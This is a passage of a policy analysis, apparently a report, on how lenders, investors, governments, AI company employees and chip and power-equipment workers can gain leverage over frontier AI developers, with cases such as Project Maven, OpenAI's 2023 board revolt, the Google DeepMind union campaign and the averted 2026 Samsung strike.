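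Lenders have little reason to ask for this unless a safety failure threatens repayment, and they have other protection against that. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for. If the debt were $40 billion and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. That is still a large loss, but it gives lenders a reason to study Anthropic's sales and the resale price of chips rather than its safety. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says that Google's TPUs, which Broadcom supplies, are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. That also makes calling a default costly for the lenders.

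Lenders do not always enforce their conditions when a borrower breaks them. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed that it had breached some terms of a $7.6 billion loan facility, and its lenders, led by Blackstone and Magnetar, waived the breaches. CoreWeave had borrowed against its chips and its customers' contracts. According to its 2025 prospectus, it had revenue of $1.9 billion in 2024, 62% of it from Microsoft, and lost $863 million. The lenders could have demanded their money back, but they would probably have ended up with many used chips and a customer looking for another supplier.

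Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, sells it chips, and agreed in September 2025 to buy up to $6.3 billion of any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. Such an agreement lets CoreWeave keep building when demand is weak and lenders might otherwise be able to insist on changes.

Lenders regain bargaining power when a borrower needs to refinance. By November 2026, rising interest rates had driven investors away from heavily indebted firms like CoreWeave. If lenders refused to refinance one of these firms, it could close quite quickly. The developers that rent computing capacity from it would then have to find capacity elsewhere, but the lenders have no contract with those developers and cannot easily ask them for an audit.

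Insurers also promise money on conditions. A fire insurer can insist on sprinklers, and an AI insurer could insist on safety tests. So far, however, insurers have tended to avoid covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some of their policies. Such exclusions would matter more to a hospital that wants to use a model than to the model's developer. With $237 billion in hand, Anthropic could pay most claims itself, while a hospital without cover might have to stop using the product or ask the developer for proof that it is safe.

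### Selling the shares

Campaigners often ask pension funds and universities to divest, meaning to sell their shares in a company and refuse to buy more. Selling a share to another investor takes no money from the company. Campaigners hope the share price will fall, so that the company has to offer investors a higher return, known as its cost of capital, when it next needs money.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen modelled the effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). When some investors refuse a group of shares, the others must hold all of them. They take on more of that group's risk than they would like, and accept it only for a higher expected return. If the shares mostly rise and fall with the rest of the market, the remaining investors can make room by holding slightly less of everything else, and they ask for very little. In a simple version with two groups of shares,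 the increase in the cost of capital is

Δ = m · v · d · (1 − ρ²) · w / (1 − w)

- m is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general over a safe investment.
- v is the variance of the targeted shares' returns divided by the variance of the market's.
- d is the targeted companies' share of the whole market.
- ρ is the correlation between the targeted shares and the rest of the market.
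- w is the share of all invested wealth that belongs to the divestors.

Suppose that m is 5%, v is 2, the targeted AI companies make up a tenth of the market, ρ is 0.7, and investors with a tenth of all invested wealth divest. The companies' cost of capital rises by 0.05 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.51 × 0.111, or about 0.06 percentage points. On the $81.3 billion of shares that Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold to the public, this is $46 million a year. Anthropic would not accept a $100 million audit to avoid that cost. The audit would be cheaper only if the divesting investors held more than about a fifth of all invested wealth.

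Berk and van Binsbergen used their model to estimate that actual ethical investing changes companies' cost of capital by less than one hundredth of a percentage point. They calculated that ethical investors would need more than 80% of all wealth to raise it by a full percentage point. They also detected no change when companies entered or left an ethical share index. They advised investors to keep their shares and vote, which is sensible at Microsoft but achieves little at Meta or Anthropic.

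The model fits Google better than OpenAI because it describes a market with many buyers, in which a company can always sell its shares at a slightly lower price. OpenAI sells large blocks of private shares to a short list of investors, and when some of them hesitated in November 2026, it raised much less than it wanted. Debt can also be harder to replace than equity, because a borrower may depend on a few banks that know its business. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Daniel Green and Boris Vallée found that when banks stopped lending to the coal industry, coal companies that relied on them borrowed less and were more likely to close coal-fired power plants. A company that burns cash and depends on loans is therefore more exposed to a refusal than Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate suggests.

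Higher financing costs may also make companies behave worse. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that polluting companies tended to pollute more when their financing costs rose, perhaps because cleaner equipment takes years to pay off. An AI developer short of money might similarly cut safety research before it cut sales staff. An investor who wants accountability would do better to offer a company cheaper financing in return for accepting a specific duty than to raise its financing costs across the board.

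### Promises not to rescue

The prospect of a government rescue also weakens investors' conditions. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop loans for the company's data centres, so that taxpayers would cover some losses. She withdrew the remark within hours. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five major developers and if one failed, others would take its place.

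Sacks's statement does not bind a future government. Congress could write the promise into law, but governments tend to make exceptions to such laws in emergencies. American law insured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank only up to $250,000 each, yet when the bank failed in 2023, regulators used an emergency exception to protect all of them. The guarantees from Google, Broadcom and Nvidia make a similar exception more likely for AI. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, notes that these guarantees may make each loan safer while concentrating the risk in the broader financial system. One developer's failure could then hurt several of the largest companies in the stock market at once.

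A law that set the conditions of a rescue in advance might be easier to keep. It could require any AI company that takes emergency public money to admit government auditors, publish reports of its serious incidents and give shares to the public. Managers would then know that waiting for a rescue would leave them worse off than accepting an investor's audit.

### What a funding crisis would change

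In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, Smith (2026) considers it quite possible that AI will be hugely profitable but one or more of its leading companies will still fail. Yahoo led the early internet and BlackBerry the early smartphone market, and both lost their lead. If OpenAI failed, its models, staff and leases would still be valuable. The most likely buyers would be companies with large profits and spare capacity, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

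The AI Now Institute expects the large cloud companies to gain whether computing stays scarce or becomes cheap. If it stays scarce, they control the supply, and if it becomes cheap, they can offer AI in products that people already use. When DeepSeek's cheap model caused Nvidia's share price to fall nearly 17% in January 2025, the shares of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. A funding crisis would therefore probably move frontier development to companies that need investors much less. Lenders would lose their best opportunity to set conditions, and at Google or Meta the founders could outvote all other shareholders.

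The sale of a failing AI company would still give officials one chance to set conditions, because a large merger needs clearance from competition authorities. A buyer in a hurry may accept substantial conditions to get it. Attorneys general won concessions from OpenAI during its restructuring, when the company faced a deadline. But American competition law makes allowance for mergers that rescue a firm that would otherwise close, and the firm's creditors would want an answer within weeks. Officials might have time only to approve the sale unless they had already written down what they wanted.

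## Employees of the AI companies: petitions, resignations and unions

Investors have little hold over a company like Google, which can pay for new models with its advertising profits. Employees may have more, because the company needs them to train those models. Staff at AI companies have signed petitions, resigned and tried to form a union, mostly over military contracts. Their most complete victory was at OpenAI in 2023, where they won the return of a chief executive whom the board had just dismissed.

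### Why a small research staff can have power

*AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (Lovely) reports that few people can do frontier research and that AI companies compete for them with pay packages that have reached a billion dollars. jhallard's essay argued that the knowledge of a handful of researchers can separate a frontier company from an average one. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that new staff at Google DeepMind's London office take so long to train that one model can replace another before they finish. Steinhorn adds that the lab hasn't had layoffs in years because it is so worried about losing people. Her sources all supported the union there, so they had a reason to stress how hard staff are to replace.

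When researchers resign, they often take their skills to a competitor. Unlike California, Britain allows reasonable non-compete agreements, so a researcher in London may have to wait before taking a similar job.

Money can also keep people from leaving. Technology companies pay their staff partly in shares that arrive over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. A researcher due $2 million of shares over the next two years would lose all of it by resigning without another offer, but would be only $200,000 worse off if a competitor offered her $1.8 million of its own shares. Her employer would then have more reason to believe that she might leave, and could respond by raising its own offer. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google, which had bought the company three years earlier, because they worried about how Google would use their inventions. Lovely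 writes that Google increased the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

An employer can also dismiss protesters, which is easier when there are few of them. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google employees think they have lost bargaining power since 2018 because of layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI. Some researchers believe in their company's work and don't want to delay it. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff are unusually devoted to Dario Amodei, though some of them are interested in organising too. The employee also thought that researchers in the United States worried more about human extinction than about military contracts. People with different worries may struggle to agree on a demand, and few have experience of unions. Only 3.7% of American workers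 in computing and mathematics belong to one.

### Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage, under a contract called Project Maven. Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel the contract and to promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

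Unlike the petition, the resignations carried an implicit threat, because Google couldn't know how many more researchers would leave. Google also had little to lose by giving way. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth only about $9 million, although internal emails suggested that the managers hoped for much more later. Google also remained free to do other work for the armed forces.

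The staff changed Google's conduct but had little effect on the Pentagon's capabilities. Palantir took over the work, and Maven later became the system through which the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude in classified settings. The staff had won a public promise from Google, but nobody outside the company could enforce it, and Alphabet dropped it less than seven years later, in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, cited geopolitical uncertainty and the need to work with governments.

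### The revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board gave the staff no detailed explanation. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. One of the three, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had signed the letter.

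No other group of AI employees has made a threat as strong as the OpenAI staff's threat to leave. They acted together, and OpenAI could not have replaced nine-tenths of its staff before its rivals overtook it. Microsoft had offered to hire them, so they had little to lose by leaving. They might have lost more by staying under the board, because the crisis endangered an upcoming sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, so the staff's threat may not have been the only reason he came back.

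It is debatable whether the revolt made anyone more accountable. The directors had made a sudden decision and failed to explain it, and the people it affected held them to account. But the board's job was to oversee OpenAI's managers and put the company's mission ahead of profit. After the revolt, any director who thought of dismissing Altman had to expect that the staff and Microsoft would reverse the decision. The board therefore lost much of its power over him, and the public gained no new right to an explanation from OpenAI.

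### Dismissals and unanswered letters

Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract in 2021 to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 Google employees occupied company offices in New York and California and demanded that Google withdraw from the contract. Google dismissed about 50 people over the protests and kept the contract. An occupation can disrupt an office for a day without delaying the development of a model, and Google could easily do without 50 people in a workforce of around 180,000. Other employees also saw from the dismissals that they could lose their jobs for protesting.

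A month later, OpenAI gave in on a much smaller matter. Reporters had discovered that it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had resigned and refused to sign. Within days of the news, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise.

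Employees protested against military contracts again in 2026. Nearly 1,000 from Google and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a letter against the Pentagon's use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Later, more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. At the end of April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the AI developer Reflection made similar agreements.

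Even the larger letter had signatures from only about 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, and nobody reported a threat to resign. Google also had more to lose by refusing than it had in 2018. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) notes that Google had spent recent years rebuilding its military business to compete with Amazon and Microsoft. The Pentagon had also just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits.

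Google came close to agreeing with the protesters in public. A spokeswoman said in April that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Google could therefore claim to share its employees' principles while signing a contract that, according to its critics, contains few enforceable limits. It would have found it harder to answer a demand for a specific clause, or for publication of the contract's terms, with a statement of principles.

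### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind staff in London concluded that letters no longer worked. They began to organise after Alphabet dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting. They joined the Communication Workers Union (CWU), and in early May 2026 its members at DeepMind voted by 98% to ask Google to recognise the union as the body that negotiates for its staff. No other frontier AI company has a recognised union.

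Only people who had already joined the CWU could vote. The percentage doesn't show how many members the union had at DeepMind or what their colleagues thought, and Google pointed out that its employees in general had not voted.

The campaign has four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and American militaries;
- the return of the promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms;
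- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for each employee to refuse to work on a project for moral reasons.

An independent body that could publish its findings or stop a project would do the most for accountability. Google agreed to something similar when it bought DeepMind in 2014, accepting a ban on military use and an independent ethics board for any artificial general intelligence that the company built. DeepMind's founders had turned down a Facebook offer worth twice as much to them. According to Lovely, who cites a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg had refused to accept an ethics board. Google's ethics board met only once, in 2015. A new one would need fixed meetings and members whom Google couldn't dismiss.

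A right to refuse would let employees act on their conscience, but Google could give the work to somebody else. If enough specialists refused the same project, Google might have nobody suitable to do it. Ending the military contracts would change Google's conduct without requiring it to explain anything.

#### A strike that managers might not notice

In May, Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that DeepMind staff around the world were also considering research strikes. They would stop work that was likely to improve Gemini significantly but keep making minor updates so that managers didn't notice. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who supported the union, told Steinhorn in December that she wasn't claiming a strike was close.

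Secrecy would protect the strikers from dismissal, but the strike would put less pressure on Google. Research projects often fail, so if Google's next model were late, managers might blame bad luck and change nothing. The strikers could announce the strike and its terms while hiding who was taking part. Google would then know what it had to do to end the strike, but would still struggle to check whether everyone had gone back to working properly.

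The damage would also be slow to appear, because Google would go on earning money from its existing models. Liguori says that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and that their owners can't withstand strikes, but a research strike deliberately leaves the maintenance running. Google could also move important research to its staff in California, unless they joined the strike. A few months' delay might still harm a company trying to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

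#### From refusal to an application

Two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, wrote to Google on 5 May and gave it ten working days to recognise them. On 19 May DeepMind's managers declined but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The offer opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend, and delayed any attempt to force recognition by law, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

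The talks did not produce an agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, accused managers of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees both for and against the union. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public tribunal that decides recognition cases, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. *CAC Outcome* (2025), published by the committee, records an earlier application by the unions concerning Google UK.

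On 1 December the staff were still waiting for the ballot. WIRED reported that a successful application would cover about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reports that Google has let another union, Prospect, speak to its British staff under new workplace access rules.

The clearest concession so far followed a resignation at DeepMind. Liguori left because she thought the company's military contracts did not require enough human control over automated decisions to kill. She also published her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticising the company. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that in early November other DeepMind staff were demanding a right to warn the public without such restrictions. Steinhorn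 writes that the company now plans to amend the clauses that bar criticism, including in contracts staff have already signed.

### What British law lets a union bargain over

The unions applied two weeks after new recognition rules took effect. The official guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, says that at least 10% of the proposed group of staff, or 120 people in a group of 1,200, must already be union members. If more than half are members, the committee can recognise the unions without a ballot. Otherwise the unions need a majority of the votes cast in a ballot. Under the previous rules they would also have needed 40% of the whole group, or 480 people, to vote for them. Now, if 600 people voted, 301 votes would be enough.

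The organisers hope that more than half will vote. A union that won with 301 votes could make Google negotiate, but Google might doubt that the union could lead 1,200 people out on strike. If the unions lose a ballot, they can't apply again for the same staff for three years. The result may also take a long time. The Central Arbitration Committee took more than a year to rule against the CWU's May 2025 application for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

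Winning recognition would not oblige Google to negotiate about ethics. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* limits bargaining in these cases to "pay, hours and holidays", unless the two sides agree to add other subjects. A recognised union can also expect consultation about training. DeepMind's managers have told staff that the law does not allow negotiation over which contracts and technologies they work on. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* also reports that business strategy and corporate governance are outside the scope of bargaining.

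Courts can interpret the phrase broadly. Jet2, a British airline, had to recognise its pilots' union but refused to discuss most of the union's proposed system for scheduling pilots' work. It argued that the law covered only terms that would become contractual rights for individual pilots. In *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), the Court of Appeal decided that most of the proposals were proper subjects for bargaining.

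This probably doesn't help DeepMind's staff much. A schedule determines when pilots work, but a contract with the Pentagon has no obvious connection with a researcher's pay, hours or holidays. The unions might be able to negotiate some consequences of a refusal, for example that nobody loses a bonus for declining a military project. They probably couldn't make Google discuss the project itself or an ethics board. Even on pay, Google would have to negotiate but would not have to agree.

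The law on strikes covers more subjects. *Part V Industrial action* of the same act protects a union from being sued for calling a strike only if there is a "trade dispute", which must relate wholly or mainly to matters such as terms of employment, duties or the allocation of work. A right to refuse military work might qualify as a term of employment, but a demand that Google end a contract with a foreign government is less likely to meet the test.

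In a 1983 dispute, the Post Office Engineering Union said that its members feared redundancy. According to XpertHR's *Industrial action*, the Court of Appeal read the union's own letters and documents and concluded that it probably could not show that this fear, rather than political objections to the government's policies, had caused the dispute. Google's lawyers could similarly use the CWU's public statements about Gaza and Iran to argue that its dispute is political.

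British unions must also hold a ballot and give the employer notice before a strike, so the CWU could not lawfully organise a secret strike. Employees who organised one without the union would have little protection against dismissal.

Union recognition could still help an ethics campaign. Staff would have regular meetings with management and an organisation that could hold a strike ballot. Google could also agree to bargain over ethics, since the law lets the two sides negotiate on any subject. Whether it agreed would depend on how much it feared losing its researchers.

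### An appeal without a threat

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, along with several executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal for government action. They did not threaten to resign, strike or refuse any task. About as many people had signed the joint letter from Google and OpenAI staff on military use, but they wanted to change their employers' contracts, while *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something no employer could provide alone.

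Appealing directly to government makes sense if the problem is competition between companies, because a law can slow all of them at once. Signing was probably also safer than protesting against a contract, because a company can't easily punish staff for a view its executives have publicly endorsed.

The signatories could influence officials only by persuading them. Officials may take a warning more seriously when it comes from people who build the technology, but they lose nothing directly by ignoring it. The appeal also depends on a government that is willing and able to regulate, which Astra Taylor and other campaigners think the United States lacks. The signatories could gain leverage by promising to refuse certain work, such as training runs above a stated size, until a law passed. They would then risk their jobs and shares, and some of the executives would probably withdraw their support.

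### Which demands companies accepted

| Episode | Who took part | Cost to the company of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 5% of Alphabet's staff signed; about a dozen resigned | Low at the time | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | More than 90% of staff | Low for the company, though directors lost their seats | Altman returned |
| Israeli cloud contract, 2024 | A small fraction of 1% of staff | Its share of $1.2 billion, and probably later government business | Google dismissed about 50 people |
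| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | A few former employees, with press coverage | Very low | OpenAI released most former staff |
| Military letters, 2026 | About 0.5% of Alphabet's staff; more than 100 people at OpenAI | High: Pentagon business, and possible retaliation | The companies signed |
| DeepMind's contract terms, 2026 | One public resignation, with support from colleagues | Very low | DeepMind plans to amend them |

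Companies gave way to their staff when they lost little by agreeing. OpenAI's staff could threaten the company's survival, but even they asked for something that most of its managers and investors already wanted. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff succeed by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that the company gives up. The company weighs this against what the project is worth, and military work was worth far more to Google in 2026 than in 2018. Lovely likewise thinks that staff can influence whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but doesn't expect them to stop the companies from trying to automate human work.

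Petitions with many signatures had less effect when nobody was ready to resign. Nearly 1,000 signatures at Google had no visible effect in 2026, but Liguori, a single researcher who had already resigned, seems to have helped change DeepMind's contracts. Liguori no longer had a job there to lose, and the company would have drawn more criticism by defending a lifelong ban on it.

The changes to exit terms contribute more to accountability than the end of Project Maven did, because former employees who can speak freely may tell regulators, courts and journalists things a company would never publish. They can't impose consequences on the company themselves, but they can help people who have the power to do so.

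These conclusions rest on six episodes at two companies. The Project Maven protest differed from the 2026 letters in the share of staff who signed, the number who resigned, the value of the work and the government's readiness to punish a refusal. Any of these differences could explain why only the Maven protest succeeded. The public record is also incomplete. Staff may win more often than the table shows, because outsiders may never hear about a project that managers quietly drop after a few senior researchers object. But newspapers probably never report most of the petitions that companies ignore, so the table may also undercount failures.

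## Workers who make the hardware, build the sites and label the data

A stoppage in a chip factory costs money within hours and can hold up companies that never employed the strikers, while a strike by AI researchers would take months to cost their employer much. *Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003) explains this difference by distinguishing two kinds of bargaining power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when they are hard to replace, because their skills are scarce or unemployment is low. They have workplace bargaining power when a stoppage in their part of the production process halts work in many other parts. Workplace bargaining power is close to the positional power described earlier in *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (Perrone, 1983).

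Workers can have one kind of power without the other. Assembly lines needed little skill, so car makers could hire almost anyone, but a few activists at the right point on the line could stop a whole plant, and a strike at a plant that made a key part could stop an entire company. Observers at the time had expected the ease of hiring to destroy the unions. Silver also argues that employers escaped this power only temporarily by moving to cheaper countries, because their new factories in Brazil, South Africa and South Korea created workforces that built strong unions of their own.

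Being able to disrupt production doesn't by itself make workers strike. Moody (2023), in *In Search of Worker Strategy*, reports that this positional power had some effect on wages but little on workers' readiness to strike. Employers may pay workers in key positions more to keep them from striking.

### Coal miners and the vote

The best-known argument that workers won political rights through their place in a supply chain concerns coal. Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, points out that by the late nineteenth century industrial countries ran on coal carried from a few regions along a small number of railways and canals. Miners, railwaymen and dockers worked in large numbers at the main junctions and could cut off the supply. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. After a wave of German mining strikes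 in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line and supported labour reforms. Mitchell thinks several decades of threats to the coal supply helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept welfare programmes and votes for all.

After the Second World War, American planners helped Western Europe switch from coal to oil. They justified spending Marshall Plan money on this partly by the need to weaken the coal miners. Oil needs fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy. Strikers find it harder to stop a pipeline than a railway, and a tanker can change course if one port closes.

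Mitchell denies that fuels determine politics, but Labban (2013), reviewing the book Mitchell later published under the same title, thinks his account implies that they do. Labban also objects that the account leaves out the newspapers, parties and shared political ideas that turned scattered strikes into a movement. If Labban is right, finding the narrowest point in a supply chain is not enough to predict the next powerful labour movement.

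Oil workers don't fit easily into any such law. In Mexico they struck repeatedly in the 1930s, and the government nationalised the industry in 1938. In Iraq in 1948, strikers shut down a pumping station that supplied fuel to the other stations on its pipeline. They held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. The Iraqi strikers had as strong a position as any coal miner, but they faced a company and a state willing to use force.

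### The strike that Samsung avoided

South Korea's chip workers had a good bargaining position in 2026, a large union and a legal right to strike. Samsung Electronics is one of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory and also makes about a third of the world's ordinary computer memory. Its largest union grew from 6,300 members in September 2025 to more than 76,000 by the end of April 2026, out of about 129,000 employees.

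Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung faces first-ever majority labor union* (2026) traces the union's growth to anger about bonuses, which Samsung capped at half of an employee's annual salary. Samsung's rival SK hynix had agreed in September 2025 to share 10% of its operating profit with staff for ten years, with no cap.

Samsung's unions asked for 15% of operating profit, an end to the cap and a 7% pay rise. Management offered about 13%, but only for 2026. When talks failed, nearly 45,000 workers planned to strike for 18 days from 21 May, according to Gioino (2026), in *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants*. The strike would have been the largest in the chip industry's history.

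A one-day walkout in April had already cut output in the affected shift, reportedly by 18% for memory chips and by 58% at the foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. Stopping a production line midway also ruins wafers, the silicon discs that become chips, at a cost of about $20,000 each. Samsung therefore began feeding fewer wafers into its factories before the strike. South Korean law requires unions to keep up work that prevents damage to equipment and materials, and a court set limits on this strike before it was due to begin.

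Estimates of the damage varied widely, with industry figures running from 30 trillion to 100 trillion won ($20–67 billion). The union, which had an obvious interest in a high figure, warned of losses of up to 30 trillion won, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung union splits as non-chip workers exit over strike demands*. A JPMorgan analyst expected just over 4 trillion won ($2.7 billion) in lost revenue, though a longer strike or a slow recovery could have cost much more.

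The government had its own reasons to prevent a strike, since Samsung and SK hynix made up almost half the value of South Korea's main stock index. The labour minister mediated, and the two sides reached a deal on 20 May, about an hour before the strike was due to start, according to The Korea Herald. Union members approved the deal a week later, with nearly 74% of the 62,616 voters in favour, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s unionised workers in South Korea approve pay deal*.

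The deal gives Samsung's chip workers an extra, uncapped bonus pool worth 10.5% of their division's profit for at least ten years, paid in Samsung shares. Wages also rise by an average of 6.2%. Management had already offered a larger percentage for one year, so by threatening to strike, the workers mainly won a share of profits for longer.

That claim could cost Samsung about 30 trillion won for 2026 if the company earned the 300 trillion won that forecasters thought possible and nearly all of it came from chips. The union said the strike would cost as much, but Samsung could owe similar sums in later years too. On JPMorgan's estimate, Samsung conceded far more than it would have lost in a short strike. It may have feared losing customers for good. About 200 of its staff had also left for SK hynix in four months, so the workers had marketplace as well as workplace bargaining power.

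### Unequal payouts

The deal divided the workers who had won it. Memory workers could expect an average of 567.1 million won ($366,900) each. Others in the chip division could expect about 161.5 million, and workers who make phones, televisions and appliances only 6 million. *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) gives a figure of about $370,000 for each of 78,000 employees, but that seems right only for memory workers.

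By early June the union had 58,270 members, nearly 18,000 fewer than in April, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung's top union loses majority status after chip-heavy bonus deal*. It no longer represented a majority of the workforce, and one rival union had grown from around 2,600 members to 20,923. Samsung will therefore face a less united workforce in its next negotiations.

In 2026, SK hynix managers wanted to pay 60% of bonuses in company shares, having promised cash a year earlier. The production workers' negotiators accepted this, but their members voted it down. *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reports that the members approved an even split three weeks later, with 57.08% in favour. By refusing the first offer, members with a bonus of 700 million won got 70 million won (about $51,000) more of it in cash. In August, before the second vote, some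 employees had formed a new union in protest at the move away from cash. Shareholders sued the chief executive, arguing that the company needed their approval to link bonuses to operating profit.

| | Samsung, May 2026 | SK hynix, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus pool | 10.5% of chip-division profit | 10% of operating profit |
| Form of payment | Company shares | Half cash, half company shares |
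| Duration | At least ten years, subject to profit targets | Until 2034 |
| Expected payment per person | 567 million won in memory, 161 million elsewhere in chips, 6 million in consumer electronics | About 700 million won |
| Vote in favour | Nearly 74% | 57% |

### What the Samsung workers could have asked for

By the four tests, Samsung's workers had leverage over their employer. Samsung could not have trained 45,000 replacements in 18 days, and the chip workers stayed together long enough to win. The union had also prepared for the cost of a strike by deciding to raise its dues during strikes from 10,000 to 50,000 won and offering 3 million won to members who joined for at least 15 days. The strike never began, so it is unknown how long the workers would have held out.

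But their demands were about pay and how Samsung calculates it. The workers did not meet the fourth test because none of their demands concerned how AI is developed or used.

They would have had trouble making such a demand. Samsung sells memory to chip designers such as Nvidia, whose customers train the models, so the union would have had to make Samsung impose conditions on its customers' customers. The Dutch government would have the same difficulty with ASML's machines. South Korean law mainly protects strikes over working conditions, so a strike about AI safety might also have been unlawful. Even so, the demand might have cost Samsung little compared with the bonuses, because memory was so scarce that the company could have replaced a lost buyer.

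The new bonus gives the workers a reason not to try. It depends on the chip division making a profit of more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028, and more than 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035. If these targets are strict thresholds, a profit of 101 trillion won in 2030 would produce a bonus pool of 10.6 trillion won, while a profit of 99 trillion won would produce none. A long moratorium on data centres could push profits below the target, and would probably also reduce the value of the shares workers had already received.

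Shares do carry votes, and a pool of 30 trillion won (about $20 billion) would buy roughly 2% of Samsung, which was worth more than $1 trillion in May 2026. If the pool stayed that large for five years and the workers kept their shares, they would own about a tenth of the company. They could then press for conditions on sales without striking, but as shareholders they would also profit from every extra chip Samsung sold.

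### A plan to organise turbine and transformer plants

In Jacobin's *Workers Have a Secret Weapon Against the AI Build-Out* (2026), Ben Carroll, a labour organiser in North Carolina, argues that workers could gain power over AI companies by organising the few American plants that make gas turbines and large transformers. He wants them to use that power for political ends.

The three companies that supply most of the world's gas turbines each have one main American turbine plant. According to Carroll's Jacobin article, GE Vernova's plant in Greenville, South Carolina, employs more than 2,500 people, Siemens Energy's in Charlotte, North Carolina, around 1,500, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' in Savannah, Georgia, more than 500. Together, the three plants employ about a tenth as many people as planned to strike at Samsung. Important transformer plants are nearby, between southern Virginia and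 South Carolina.

Carroll's organisation, the Southern Workers Assembly, recruits activists to take jobs in strategic factories and form committees there. For two years it has focused mainly on electric vehicles and batteries, and it is only now extending the programme to power equipment. He hopes these workers will join a general strike on 1 May 2028. He reports no strike vote, and no union with majority support, at any of the three turbine plants.

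American employers also make it hard to get that far. In an interview with Phenomenal World (2025), Ben Fong describes how companies campaign against unions, illegally fire supporters and go to court over who may vote. He calls the chances of winning both an election and a contract without a strike "really slim". Workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022, and three years later Amazon still refused to recognise it. Two of the turbine plants are in the Carolinas, which have some of the lowest rates of union membership in the country.

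Even a well-supported strike might take a long time to hurt an AI company. Buyers can't easily get turbines elsewhere because of the long backlog, but they are already waiting years, and a one-month stoppage would add only about a month. It would not cut power to data centres that are already running. The government could also shorten the wait for American data-centre companies. According to Carroll, the White House was considering moving them ahead of foreign customers in GE Vernova's queue.

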